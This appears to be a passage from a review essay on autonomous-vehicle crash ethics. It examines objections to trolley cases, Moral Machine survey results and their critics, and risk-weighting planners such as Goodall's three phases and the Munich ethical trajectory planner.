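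|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 6 | None: braking is always better |

Better sensors would improve the estimate of what the truck will do, but they would never show which row to use. Keeling's reply succeeds to that extent, because somebody has to make a moral judgement before the probabilities are useful.

But trolley cases give only part of that judgement. If a person condemns the transplant surgeon, they think killing one is worse than letting five die, which rules out the first two rows. Their verdict doesn't show whether the loss should be 6 or 600, and the difference matters a lot once the pedestrian might survive. If swerving has a 1% chance of killing the pedestrian, a loss of 6 means the car should swerve when the chance that the truck keeps coming is above 1.2%, while a loss of 600 means it should never swerve.

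Nyholm and Smids's objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Cases with certain outcomes cannot show how much less wrong it is to impose a small risk of death than to kill, or whether it matters that the person at risk agreed to the risk or benefits from it. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that none of the principles drawn from four decades of trolley cases could handle "garden-variety risk". Foot knew that outcomes are rarely certain, but she left risk out because her subject was medicine. Doctors sometimes do know how a course of action will end, whereas the outcome of a car's action on a public road is almost never certain in advance.

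The objection about responsibility is easier to answer. Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Kamm argue that someone whose recklessness causes a dangerous situation may have to bear more of the risk, whereas everyone in standard trolley cases is equally innocent. Keeling replies that this shows only that trolley cases are not the whole answer. If it matters whether a car kills someone or lets someone die, it still matters when fault is also relevant. Designers would still need to know how the two combine, for instance when the skidding motorcyclist had been racing.

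Philosophers can also write new cases that include the blame and risk missing from the famous ones, so the omission is a fault of those examples rather than of the method. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest cases that state who would be legally liable, or in which a switch has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. Foot had already allowed that it might matter whether a victim was uninvolved in the danger or had caused it.

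### Software that learns

Himmelreich next objects that trolley cases suit a car that follows explicit rules, whereas many engineers now use neural networks that learn from examples. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* discusses end-to-end driving models, which developers train largely by behaviour cloning, where the software learns to imitate recorded driving. Such software has no line of code where an engineer could write a rule like "steer towards the one".

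Keeling accepts this as "a decisive objection" to one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have designed what Keeling calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a description of a crash and return the actions that the car may perform. Derek Leben, for example, has proposed choosing the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival. These algorithms need explicit rules, and they assume that the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Keeling sees no good reason to expect either.

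The objection is weaker for the modular planners that score paths with a cost function, because their engineers do write down weights. But the car would still need the missing information about people and their chances.

Keeling defends the other uses of trolley cases with a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. A utilitarian may believe that the right action is the one that produces the most good, but advise people to act from kindness and gratitude because those who calculate tend to produce less good. Similarly, a principle that philosophers derive from trolley cases could explain what makes a car's behaviour acceptable without appearing in its software. Engineers, philosophers and others affected by the car would use the principle while designing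 it.

Keeling's example is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it permits killing one person if the event that causes the death also saves a larger number, as in diverting a trolley. It forbids killing one person merely as a means to saving the others, as in pushing the man off the footbridge. Keeling doesn't defend the principle but thinks it is the sort of consideration designers should discuss.

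A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, reviewed by Hölzer, contains a road version of the footbridge case. An empty self-driving car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small automated car, with a passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this is impermissible, and it is also impermissible under Kamm's principle. A company could follow that judgment by never building a function that uses one of its cars as a barrier against another. The cars would not need to recognise the situation or have any concept of using someone as a means, and the company could do this however the cars had learned to drive.

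Keeling's reply works best here, but it also weakens the case for an ethical procedure in the machine, because once designers have applied the principle, the car may have no ethical tradeoffs left to make.

### Who should settle the question

Himmelreich also argues that trolley cases lead to the wrong kind of answer. In a trolley case, an individual decides what is right, whereas a society has to decide what to allow on its roads, and its members disagree deeply about when one person should die to save others. No philosopher's solution is likely to win broad acceptance. On this view, the problem is political and needs a compromise that people with different values can live with.

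Nyholm recounts an episode that gives the argument some support. At the 2016 Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Surveys had suggested that buyers wanted such cars, but the remark caused an outcry. Von Hugo retracted it and said that Mercedes had not yet decided.

Keeling agrees that an acceptable design needs broad public support but denies that moral arguments prevent it from getting that support. Most people think the wrongness of an act is one reason to make it a crime, and laws against theft and murder rest partly on this idea. Public support is also not enough, because if most people wanted cars to follow an immoral principle, its immorality would still be a reason to reject it. Keeling takes Himmelreich to be proposing a social choice in the economists' sense, a procedure that derives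 a collective ranking only from individual preferences and so gives moral reasons no weight of their own.

Nyholm points out that Himmelreich used the phrase more loosely. Himmelreich had in mind something closer to John Rawls's political philosophy, in which citizens deliberate to find principles they can all accept from their different points of view. Moral arguments have a place in such deliberation, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

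Keeling successfully defends a role for moral argument in politics, but uses the easy example of murder, which almost everyone agrees is wrong. People disagree about the crashes that trolley cases describe. A trolley case can show what a proposed rule would permit, and so persuade its supporters to change it, but it doesn't give philosophers or carmakers the authority to impose an answer on everyone else.

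### Training for the rare crash

Nyholm and Smids also contrast the person in a trolley case, who decides alone and on the spot, with the people who program cars, who decide together, in advance and for many situations at once. Keeling's formula doesn't address this difference. Nyholm and Smids mention a reviewer's suggestion that minimising expected deaths may be easier to justify as a goal of such planning than as a standard for judging a driver in an emergency.

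Basl and Behrends base their objection on this difference. Developers cannot insert a verdict directly into software that learns, just as a trainer cannot teach a dog to sit by rewiring its brain. Developers instead choose examples and mark some responses as desirable, much as the trainer arranges situations and rewards what the dog does in them. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to fill half the training data with unavoidable crashes because handling them well is so important. The other wants to leave those crashes out because they are rare, and the extra training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or even cause more crashes.

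The second programmer could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in one year a fleet has ten crashes in which the car must hit either one person or five, and that cars not trained for such crashes always hit the five.

| Training data | Deaths in ordinary driving | Deaths in the ten dilemmas | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving only | 100 | 50 | 150 |
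| Half ordinary driving, half dilemmas | 160 | 10 | 170 |

On the principle of saving the most lives, the tram driver should steer towards the one man, but the programmers here should choose a car that hits the five. Basl and Behrends do not think this makes trolley cases useless. The programmers have applied the lesson of the tram case correctly, because they are deciding how to train the car for everything it will meet, not what it should do in one crash.

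They don't measure how much extra crash data harms ordinary driving, and it may do no harm at all. Developers might add simulated dilemmas without removing any other training data. If this didn't make ordinary driving worse, the same principle would support doing it. The argument still shows that deciding what a car should do in a dilemma doesn't settle how to train it, since the training also affects how it drives in other situations.

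Engineers could instead write a separate emergency rule by hand and add it to a planner. This would avoid the competition for training data but bring a similar difficulty, because the car must first recognise that it is in a dilemma, and Himmelreich notes that whether a collision is unavoidable is a matter of probability. If real dilemmas occur once in a billion kilometres and the software wrongly detects one every ten million, there will be 100 false alarms for each real case. In any false alarm, the rule might steer the car towards one person when it need not have hit anybody.

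De Freitas and colleagues go further than Basl and Behrends. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* they warn that dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use, and that neither engineers nor policymakers should rely on them. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* turns to tests of everyday driving instead. Examiners assume that people who pass a driving test have enough common sense to behave ethically in new situations. Automated vehicles do not get the same assumption, and probably should not, so somebody needs to test whether they have that common sense.

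Engineers have good reason to set trolley cases aside. A developer with a limited budget will almost certainly prevent more deaths by testing how a car behaves near a school than by refining its choice between two groups of victims. Keeling agrees that trolley cases will not make cars better at avoiding harm, but compares the complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. Trolley cases are more useful for policy. A regulator who wants to forbid cars from favouring their passengers, for example, should imagine situations, even unlikely ones, in which that rule would have terrible results, so as to find mistakes in it before it applies to every car in a country.

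### From a moral difference to a machine that detects it

Nyholm's 2023 review is more favourable to trolley cases than his earlier article with Smids, which concluded that the trolley literature was perhaps not even a particularly good place to look for guidance. The review discusses the complaint that the comparison with trolley cases is frivolous. When the novelist Dorothy Allison heard of a choice between using a single lifeboat to save five people or one, she refused to answer and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood finds this more sensible than most philosophers' responses. For a car, the equivalent question is often why it was travelling so fast past a hidden crossing.

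Nyholm nevertheless recommends trolley cases as one method among several. He argues that the comparison is bound to be useful at least indirectly, because listing the differences between trolleys and cars shows what matters about cars. But almost any poor analogy would be useful in this way. Keeling argues that the cases can expose a bad principle, which is a stronger reason to keep them.

Trolley cases can expose a bad principle, but this does not show that a car should have an explicit ethical procedure. Even if they prove that some feature of a crash matters morally, they do not show that the car must detect that feature and weigh it. The car would have to detect the feature reliably in the time available, and acting on it would have to produce better results than a fixed response that the designers chose with the feature already in mind. Trolley cases cannot provide evidence on either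 point, because they stipulate what the car knows and what will happen.

The answer probably differs from one feature to another. A car can often count the pedestrians in front of it, though not the people inside an oncoming truck. Fault is much harder to detect, since a pedestrian who runs into the road may be reckless, but may also be a child or someone escaping an attacker. A car may not need to detect the difference between doing harm and allowing it. If it never drives into one person to prevent someone else's crash, it does not have to compare lives. It will brake as the motorcyclist skids towards the crowd, which is what Keeling thinks it may do.

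## The Moral Machine and surveys of public preference

Philosophers who argue from trolley cases rely mostly on their own judgments and those of their colleagues. Psychologists have put similar cases to the public, partly because a car that follows a sound principle does little good if nobody will ride in it. Their surveys produced the best-known data in this field, but researchers still disagree about what carmakers and regulators should do with the data.

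### Approving of a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents, conducted between June and November 2015. The participants, about 1,900 in all, came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. The 259 people in the third survey imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a relative. Even those who pictured a relative rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale.

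Far fewer wanted to own such a car. When participants in the third survey imagined a relative in the car with them, their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between several algorithms. The one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car to buy themselves. In PBS's *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says*, Bonnefon compared this attitude to how people see taxes, where it is great if everyone pays but also not bad if everyone else does.

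A law could keep people from leaving the sacrifice to others, but most participants disliked that idea too. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying the spread of safer cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would prevent 1,000 deaths a year by switching to automated cars, and ten more by making them sacrifice passengers where this saves lives. If the law delayed the switch by one year, the ten lives it saved annually would take a century to make up for the 1,000 lost.

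This argument relies on people's predictions about what they would buy, made when hardly any of them could have ridden in a driverless car. Bonnefon and his co-authors warn that the gap may not last, and later evidence suggests that such predictions change easily. For *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues asked 406 people in November 2021 how likely they were to use various automated cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.62 after a description of a car's technical abilities. It dropped to 0.38 after the next description, which dealt with crashes, and later reached 0.68 after favourable information. All the descriptions drew on real data about cars that performed comparably. A regulator should therefore be slow to abandon a good rule because of what people said in 2015 about buying cars.

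### How a visitor met a dilemma

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website called the Moral Machine to put a much wider range of dilemmas to people around the world. The site opened in June 2016. For each dilemma, a visitor saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each picture showed who would die. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred, and each session had 13 dilemmas.

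Each side had between one and five characters, chosen from a set of 20 that included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas concentrated on six features, with two dilemmas for each:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or overweight
- higher or lower social status

The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. In the other 12, the software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

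The researchers relied on the site going viral rather than drawing a sample. Each session ended with a summary comparing the visitor's choices with everyone else's, and visitors could share it on social media, which helped the site spread. By December 2017, 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. About 586,000 of them gave information about themselves, and only 27% of these were women, according to *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), a form that accompanies the article. Most of this group were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

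### What an effect of 0.49 means

Because several features changed at once, the researchers could not tell from a single click which of them had mattered. They used conjoint analysis to separate the features' effects by comparing choices across many random combinations. For each feature, they calculated how often visitors spared the characters who had it, subtracted how often visitors spared the characters on the other side, and averaged the difference over all the other features.

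The example below uses invented figures. A car must hit either a young or an elderly pedestrian, one of whom is crossing legally. A hundred visitors see each version.

| Who is crossing legally | Visitors who spare the young person | Visitors who spare the elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| The young person | 90 | 10 |
| The elderly person | 60 | 40 |

Visitors spare the young person in 150 of 200 decisions, or 75%, and the elderly person in 25%. The effect of age is the difference, 0.50. In the same decisions, visitors spare the lawful pedestrian 90 times in the first row and 40 times in the second, or 65% of the time, and the other pedestrian 35% of the time. The effect of obeying the law is therefore 0.30.

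In the real data the effect of age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect would be the same if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, sparing the young half the time by chance. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of visitors thought cars should favour the young.

The size of an effect also depends on which pairs the researchers showed. Young characters always faced older ones, and men always faced women. The supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) considers adding pairs of similar groups, such as men against men, and giving them equal weight. This would roughly halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of numbers unchanged, and increase the other three. If an engineer used the published effects as weights in a cost function, those weights would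 therefore partly reflect the website's design.

### The strongest preferences and the three clusters

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and, less strongly, women, athletes and business executives. Their preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak, and their preference for leaving the car on its course was the weakest, with an effect of 0.06.

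Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants each, grouping countries whose nine effects were similar. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence.

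The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern cluster. Visitors from the Southern cluster also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

Some differences followed economic and social conditions. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers, perhaps because they were used to people obeying rules. These patterns make it unlikely that visitors were clicking at random. But they also suggest that some answers reflect local inequality, which few people would want a car's decisions to reproduce.

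The lopsided sample is a less serious problem than it might appear. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by gender, age, income and education, the effects kept the same direction and order, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting can't correct for other ways in which the website's users may be unusual. The main dispute, though, is about the question participants were asked.

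### The answer that visitors could not give

A visitor to the Moral Machine website who thought a car should ignore gender could not say so, and had to choose whether the man or the woman died. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered by analysing answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two groups, as on the website, and their answers were similar to those of its visitors. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

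Adding an option to treat both groups equally changed the results. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer except when the groups differed in size.

In their reply, published with the article, the Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

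Bigman and Gray had already tested a less flattering description of equal treatment with 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording mattered. Yet 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. The exception was jaywalking, where 53.1% now preferred to spare the person who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features.

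The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from nine sliders, which visitors could adjust after a session to show how much each feature should matter. The middle position meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. It was not the most common answer for age, number of characters, species or obeying the law.

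Evidence from both sides indicates that people want cars to save more people rather than fewer, and don't want them to consider gender, fitness or status. Whether people want cars to consider age remains unsettled. The sliders avoid the loaded wording, but each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the visitor's final setting. Bigman and Gray's questions had no such starting point, but participants may have chosen equal treatment because it sounded respectable.

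### Time pressure and virtual roads

Tolmeijer and her co-authors also tested whether more realistic dilemmas change people's answers. Their 406 participants each considered eight situations in which a car could swerve, putting its passengers at risk, or continue towards pedestrians. The pictures showed the scene from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker. About half the participants had at most 15 seconds to answer, and everyone could choose "no preference".

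Participants wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of answers and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that forcing people to choose produces partly biased results. That is fair, but the general pattern held even when people could state no preference. Swerving was favoured in 81% of answers when pedestrians outnumbered passengers and the car had a red light, compared with 46% when passengers outnumbered pedestrians and the car had a green light. As on the Moral Machine, people cared about how many people were on each side and who was obeying the law.

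Time pressure made little difference. People with a 15-second limit favoured swerving in 64% of their answers and those without one in 61%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. But 15 seconds is a very long time in a crash. The researchers chose that limit because people in a trial run had needed 15.5 seconds on average, so it was only slightly uncomfortable.

The viewpoint of the picture had no clear effect either. In an earlier virtual-reality experiment, by contrast, people who saw the scene from a pedestrian's viewpoint were more likely to recommend actions that would protect themselves. Tolmeijer and her colleagues suspect that still pictures are not vivid enough to produce this reaction. If so, most surveys miss it because they use pictures.

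Some survey results, such as the preference for saving more lives, seem to hold up in virtual reality. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite studies which suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice some to save a greater number in virtual reality than on paper. The virtual driving study *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title, which also fits that preference. But the deaths in a simulator aren't real, and its designers still decide which actions are possible and how each will end.

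### What a car can perceive

In the Moral Machine's scenarios, the car could always identify everyone involved and predict who would die. Awad and his co-authors call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. Cars can perceive some of the nine features better than others. For example, a car may be able to tell a person from a dog, but it has no obvious way to recognise an executive.

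Age is somewhere in between, and even a fairly accurate detector could be misleading. Suppose that one pedestrian in 20 is a child and that the car classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults correctly. Among 1,000 pedestrians, it would correctly identify 45 of the 50 children but also mistake 95 of the 950 adults for children. About two thirds of the pedestrians it classified as children would be adults. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a feature is uncommon and the detector is imperfect. A policy of sparing children could then shift risk onto some adults to protect other adults whose height or clothing led the car to classify them as children.

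The same difficulty limits what we can learn about cars by giving these dilemmas to a language model. The person who types in the dilemma has already done the perception, by stating that there are three passengers and a child and that swerving will kill the passengers. The answer shows how the model responds to a moral question in words, but it provides no evidence about a planner that receives uncertain positions and speeds and has to return a path within a fraction of a second. If a developer used a language model inside a car's planner, its answers would be more relevant, but a useful test would still have to run the whole system on sensor data and record where the car went.

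### From preferences to policy

Keeling notes that most people could want something immoral, so even perfect knowledge of what people want would not show that a car should do it. The Moral Machine never asked visitors to choose between ethnic groups, but Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane cite smaller studies of trolley cases in which some people discriminated by race or social class. The philosopher John Harris dismisses the Moral Machine as "useless", arguing that who lives and dies should not depend on individual preferences.

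Awad and his colleagues write that policymakers should know what the public expects but should not treat the Moral Machine data as decisive. A government that gives children no special protection, for example, will have to explain that choice when a self-driving car kills a child. European law already forbids such cars to weigh personal characteristics, and the survey could help officials anticipate the public reaction without giving them a reason to change the law.

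Savulescu and colleagues defend a larger role for public opinion. If regulators ignored it and relied on moral theory, they would have to choose between theories that disagree about trolley cases. Those theories also rest partly on the intuitions of philosophers, a small and unusual group whose intuitions are also sensitive to how a question is worded. In a democracy, public support for a policy is also a reason in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

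Their proposal, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, starts with survey answers. Researchers first discard answers that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample, and check where possible whether people act as they say they would. Policymakers and experts, ideally informed by citizens' juries, then compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. A preference has a strong claim to shape policy if it is widespread and fits several theories, and no claim if it conflicts with every reasonable theory.

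They try this on the Moral Machine with utilitarianism, contractualism and a Kantian approach. Their version of contractualism, simplified from Rawls, favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know which person in the situation they would be. The Kantian approach, as they describe it, forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian approach | Result |
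|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | For | Probably for | Against | Needs more deliberation; perhaps only large age gaps should count |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Discard |

The contractualist argument for saving the greater number rests on each person's chance of survival. Someone who is equally likely to be any of six people has a five in six chance of surviving if the car saves the group of five, but only a one in two chance if it tosses a coin. In a study of scarce medical care that Savulescu and his colleagues cite, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin between five and one.

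The method works well for gender because it provides a reason to reject a preference that millions of visitors expressed. It is less convincing for age. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane judge the Moral Machine's data robust partly because visitors had broadly the same preferences regardless of their background or whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. But when Bigman and Gray changed the available answers, the preference for the young largely disappeared. By the method's own standard, that preference should probably not have passed the first stage. The method also has no fixed answer when some theories support a popular preference and others don't, which is when a regulator most needs help.

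The preference for saving more people has the best support. It holds when the question is reworded and when respondents can state no preference, and it is consistent with two of the three theories. A carmaker could reasonably take it into account, but it doesn't follow that the public wants cars to compare groups of victims. The Moral Machine's cars had no brakes. Tolmeijer and her colleagues also ruled out an emergency stop, because an earlier survey had found that people preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this led to the best outcome.

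## Explicit procedures for weighing harms

A carmaker that wants its cars to compare people's risks must turn its moral principle into a calculation. For each possible path, the software must assign a number to the risk for each person who might be hurt, combine the numbers into a score, and repeat the calculation a moment later. Most publications on ethical decisions by self-driving cars don't discuss technical implementation, according to a 2023 review cited by Hölzer.

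### Goodall's three phases

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) is an early exception. In one example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. This avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane, but the bus probably won't, and the crash will then be severe. The car could add up the risks of each path, as in Goodall's later work on risk management.

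Goodall thinks the probabilities are the hardest part technically and the severities are the hardest part morally. If engineers measured severity by likely injury, a car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, so people who had paid for protection would become targets.

Goodall therefore proposed developing the car's ethics in three phases. In the first, the car follows published rules that developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists have agreed on, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. In the second, a neural network learns from recorded and simulated crashes that people have scored, without time pressure, as more or less ethical. The first-phase rules still limit the network. In the third, software translates the network's decisions into ordinary language so that investigators can find out why a car acted as it did.

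If the first-phase rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should "brake and evade". The car would often need this fallback in the hardest crashes, where rules tend to conflict. But the fallback doesn't specify which way to steer, and on the bridge the car can only go over the edge or into the gap beside the bus.

### From a detected object to a risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published working code for a planner. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths and calculates every road user's risk on each path by multiplying the probability *p* of a collision by its harm *H*.

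A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner uses this prediction to calculate the probability that the car will overlap with that road user at each moment.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of a serious injury, which Geisslinger and his co-authors estimated from American crash reports. It depends mainly on Δ*v*, the sudden change in velocity that a collision causes. For road user A in a collision with road user B:

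Δ*v*ₐ = *m*ᵦ / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) × √(*v*ₐ² + *v*ᵦ² − 2*v*ₐ*v*ᵦ cos *α*)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 47.6 km/h and the car's by only 2.4 km/h. The planner then converts the change into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*area))

The constants come from the crash data and differ between people inside vehicles and unprotected road users. *c*area also depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. By design, the model leaves out age, gender and property damage.

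A single path can bring the car close to the same person several times, so the planner keeps only the highest value of *p* × *H* along the path. If a cyclist faces a 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.3 and, a moment later, a 1% chance of one with a harm of 0.8, the cyclist's risk is 0.008.

The formulas include only road users the sensors detect, so a missed pedestrian adds nothing to the calculated risk of any path. They also count road users rather than people, so they appear to give a full bus the same weight as a car with only a driver.

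### Four principles and a cap

The planner combines the individual risks into one risk cost, using a weight *w* for each principle:

*J*risk = *w*B*J*B + *w*E*J*E + *w*M*J*M − *w*B*J*R

- *J*B covers total risk. It is the average of all road users' risks.
- *J*E covers equality. It is the average difference in risk between every two road users.
- *J*M covers the worst-off. It is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, a higher power makes this term smaller.
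- *J*R covers responsibility. It reduces the weight of people who helped to create the danger, by multiplying each person's risk by a share of responsibility *r* between 0 and 1.

A driver who breaks a traffic rule gets a share of responsibility, and motor vehicles always get a small share because of the danger they bring to the road. Assigning responsibility this way is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop.

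Geisslinger and colleagues intend this term to make the planner less protective of such people without giving it a reason to endanger them. Their printed formula doesn't ensure this, because it divides total risk, but not responsibility, by the number of road users. Suppose there are three road users and one has an *r* of 0.5. Adding 0.01 to that person's risk raises *J*B by 0.0033 and *J*R by 0.005. If both terms have the same weight, together they reward the planner for endangering that person. This may be a slip in the notation, and dividing the responsibility term by three as well would correct it.

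Averaging also has the odd effect of lowering the measured risk when safe people are nearby. If three people each face a risk of 0.02, the average is 0.02. If the sensors also detect seven people standing safely across the road, the average drops to 0.006, although the three are in as much danger as before. With equal weights, the equality term offsets only part of this drop. The penalties for delay and discomfort stay the same, so the presence of safe bystanders makes the car slightly more likely to endanger the three to save time.

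The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. Below this cap, it adds penalties for delay and discomfort to the penalty for risk, so a large enough saving in time can justify some extra risk. It chooses a path above the cap only if every available path exceeds it, and then it considers risk alone. A car behind a group of cyclists would therefore stay there if the risk of overtaking exceeded the cap, however late its passengers were.

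### Three people and two paths

To compare all the measures, suppose that path A gives each of three people a 4% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, which is a risk of 0.02. Path B gives one of them a 25% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2, which is a risk of 0.05, and gives the other two no risk.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.06 | 0.05 | B |
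| Average risk (*J*B) | 0.020 | 0.017 | B |
| Average difference in risk (*J*E) | 0 | 0.033 | A |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.02 | 0.05 | A |
| Greatest possible harm, however unlikely | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |

Minimising the total favours B, while protecting the person at greatest risk favours A. But the planner's term for the worst-off favours B, because it ignores how likely the harm is. An instruction to "protect the worst-off" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether that means the person with the highest risk or the person who could suffer the worst injury.

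If the planner used only average risk and equality, it would choose A whenever the weight on equality was more than a tenth of the weight on average risk. With the worst-off term included and all weights equal, the planner picks B when the exponent *γ* is 5 and A when it is 6. The exponent therefore decides who is put at risk in this case, though few people would recognise it as an ethical setting. A cap of 0.03 would rule out B whatever the weights were.

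There is a good argument for path B if chance determines which of the three people is exposed. Before anyone knows who it will be, each has an expected risk of 0.017, lower than the 0.02 they would face on path A, so all three could reasonably agree to B. The argument fails if the exposed person is always the cyclist, and a planner that scores one moment at a time cannot detect whether the same kind of person is repeatedly exposed.

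*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* mentions a published objection to the Munich planner, that some of its principles can directly oppose each other. This example shows that they can, but that is a reason to combine the principles openly rather than keep only one. The more serious problem is that nobody has shown what the weights should be.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They weighted the ethical principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

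In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. This suggests that a car can protect others much better with little added risk to its passengers.

The risk figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the planner's own model produced them and a planner should score well on a quantity it minimises. The harm in the simulated crashes is a better check, since it depends on what happened in the simulation. It broadly matched the risk results, but for pedestrians and cyclists the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The team's university, TUM (2023), announced that tests on public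 roads would follow, using a research vehicle called EDGAR.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises the planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. The car's exact path may be available to the planner but not to a driver who has the car in a blind spot. The criticism also covers differences in how badly each side would be hurt. That part seems unfair, because the Munich harm model calculates the harm to each side separately.

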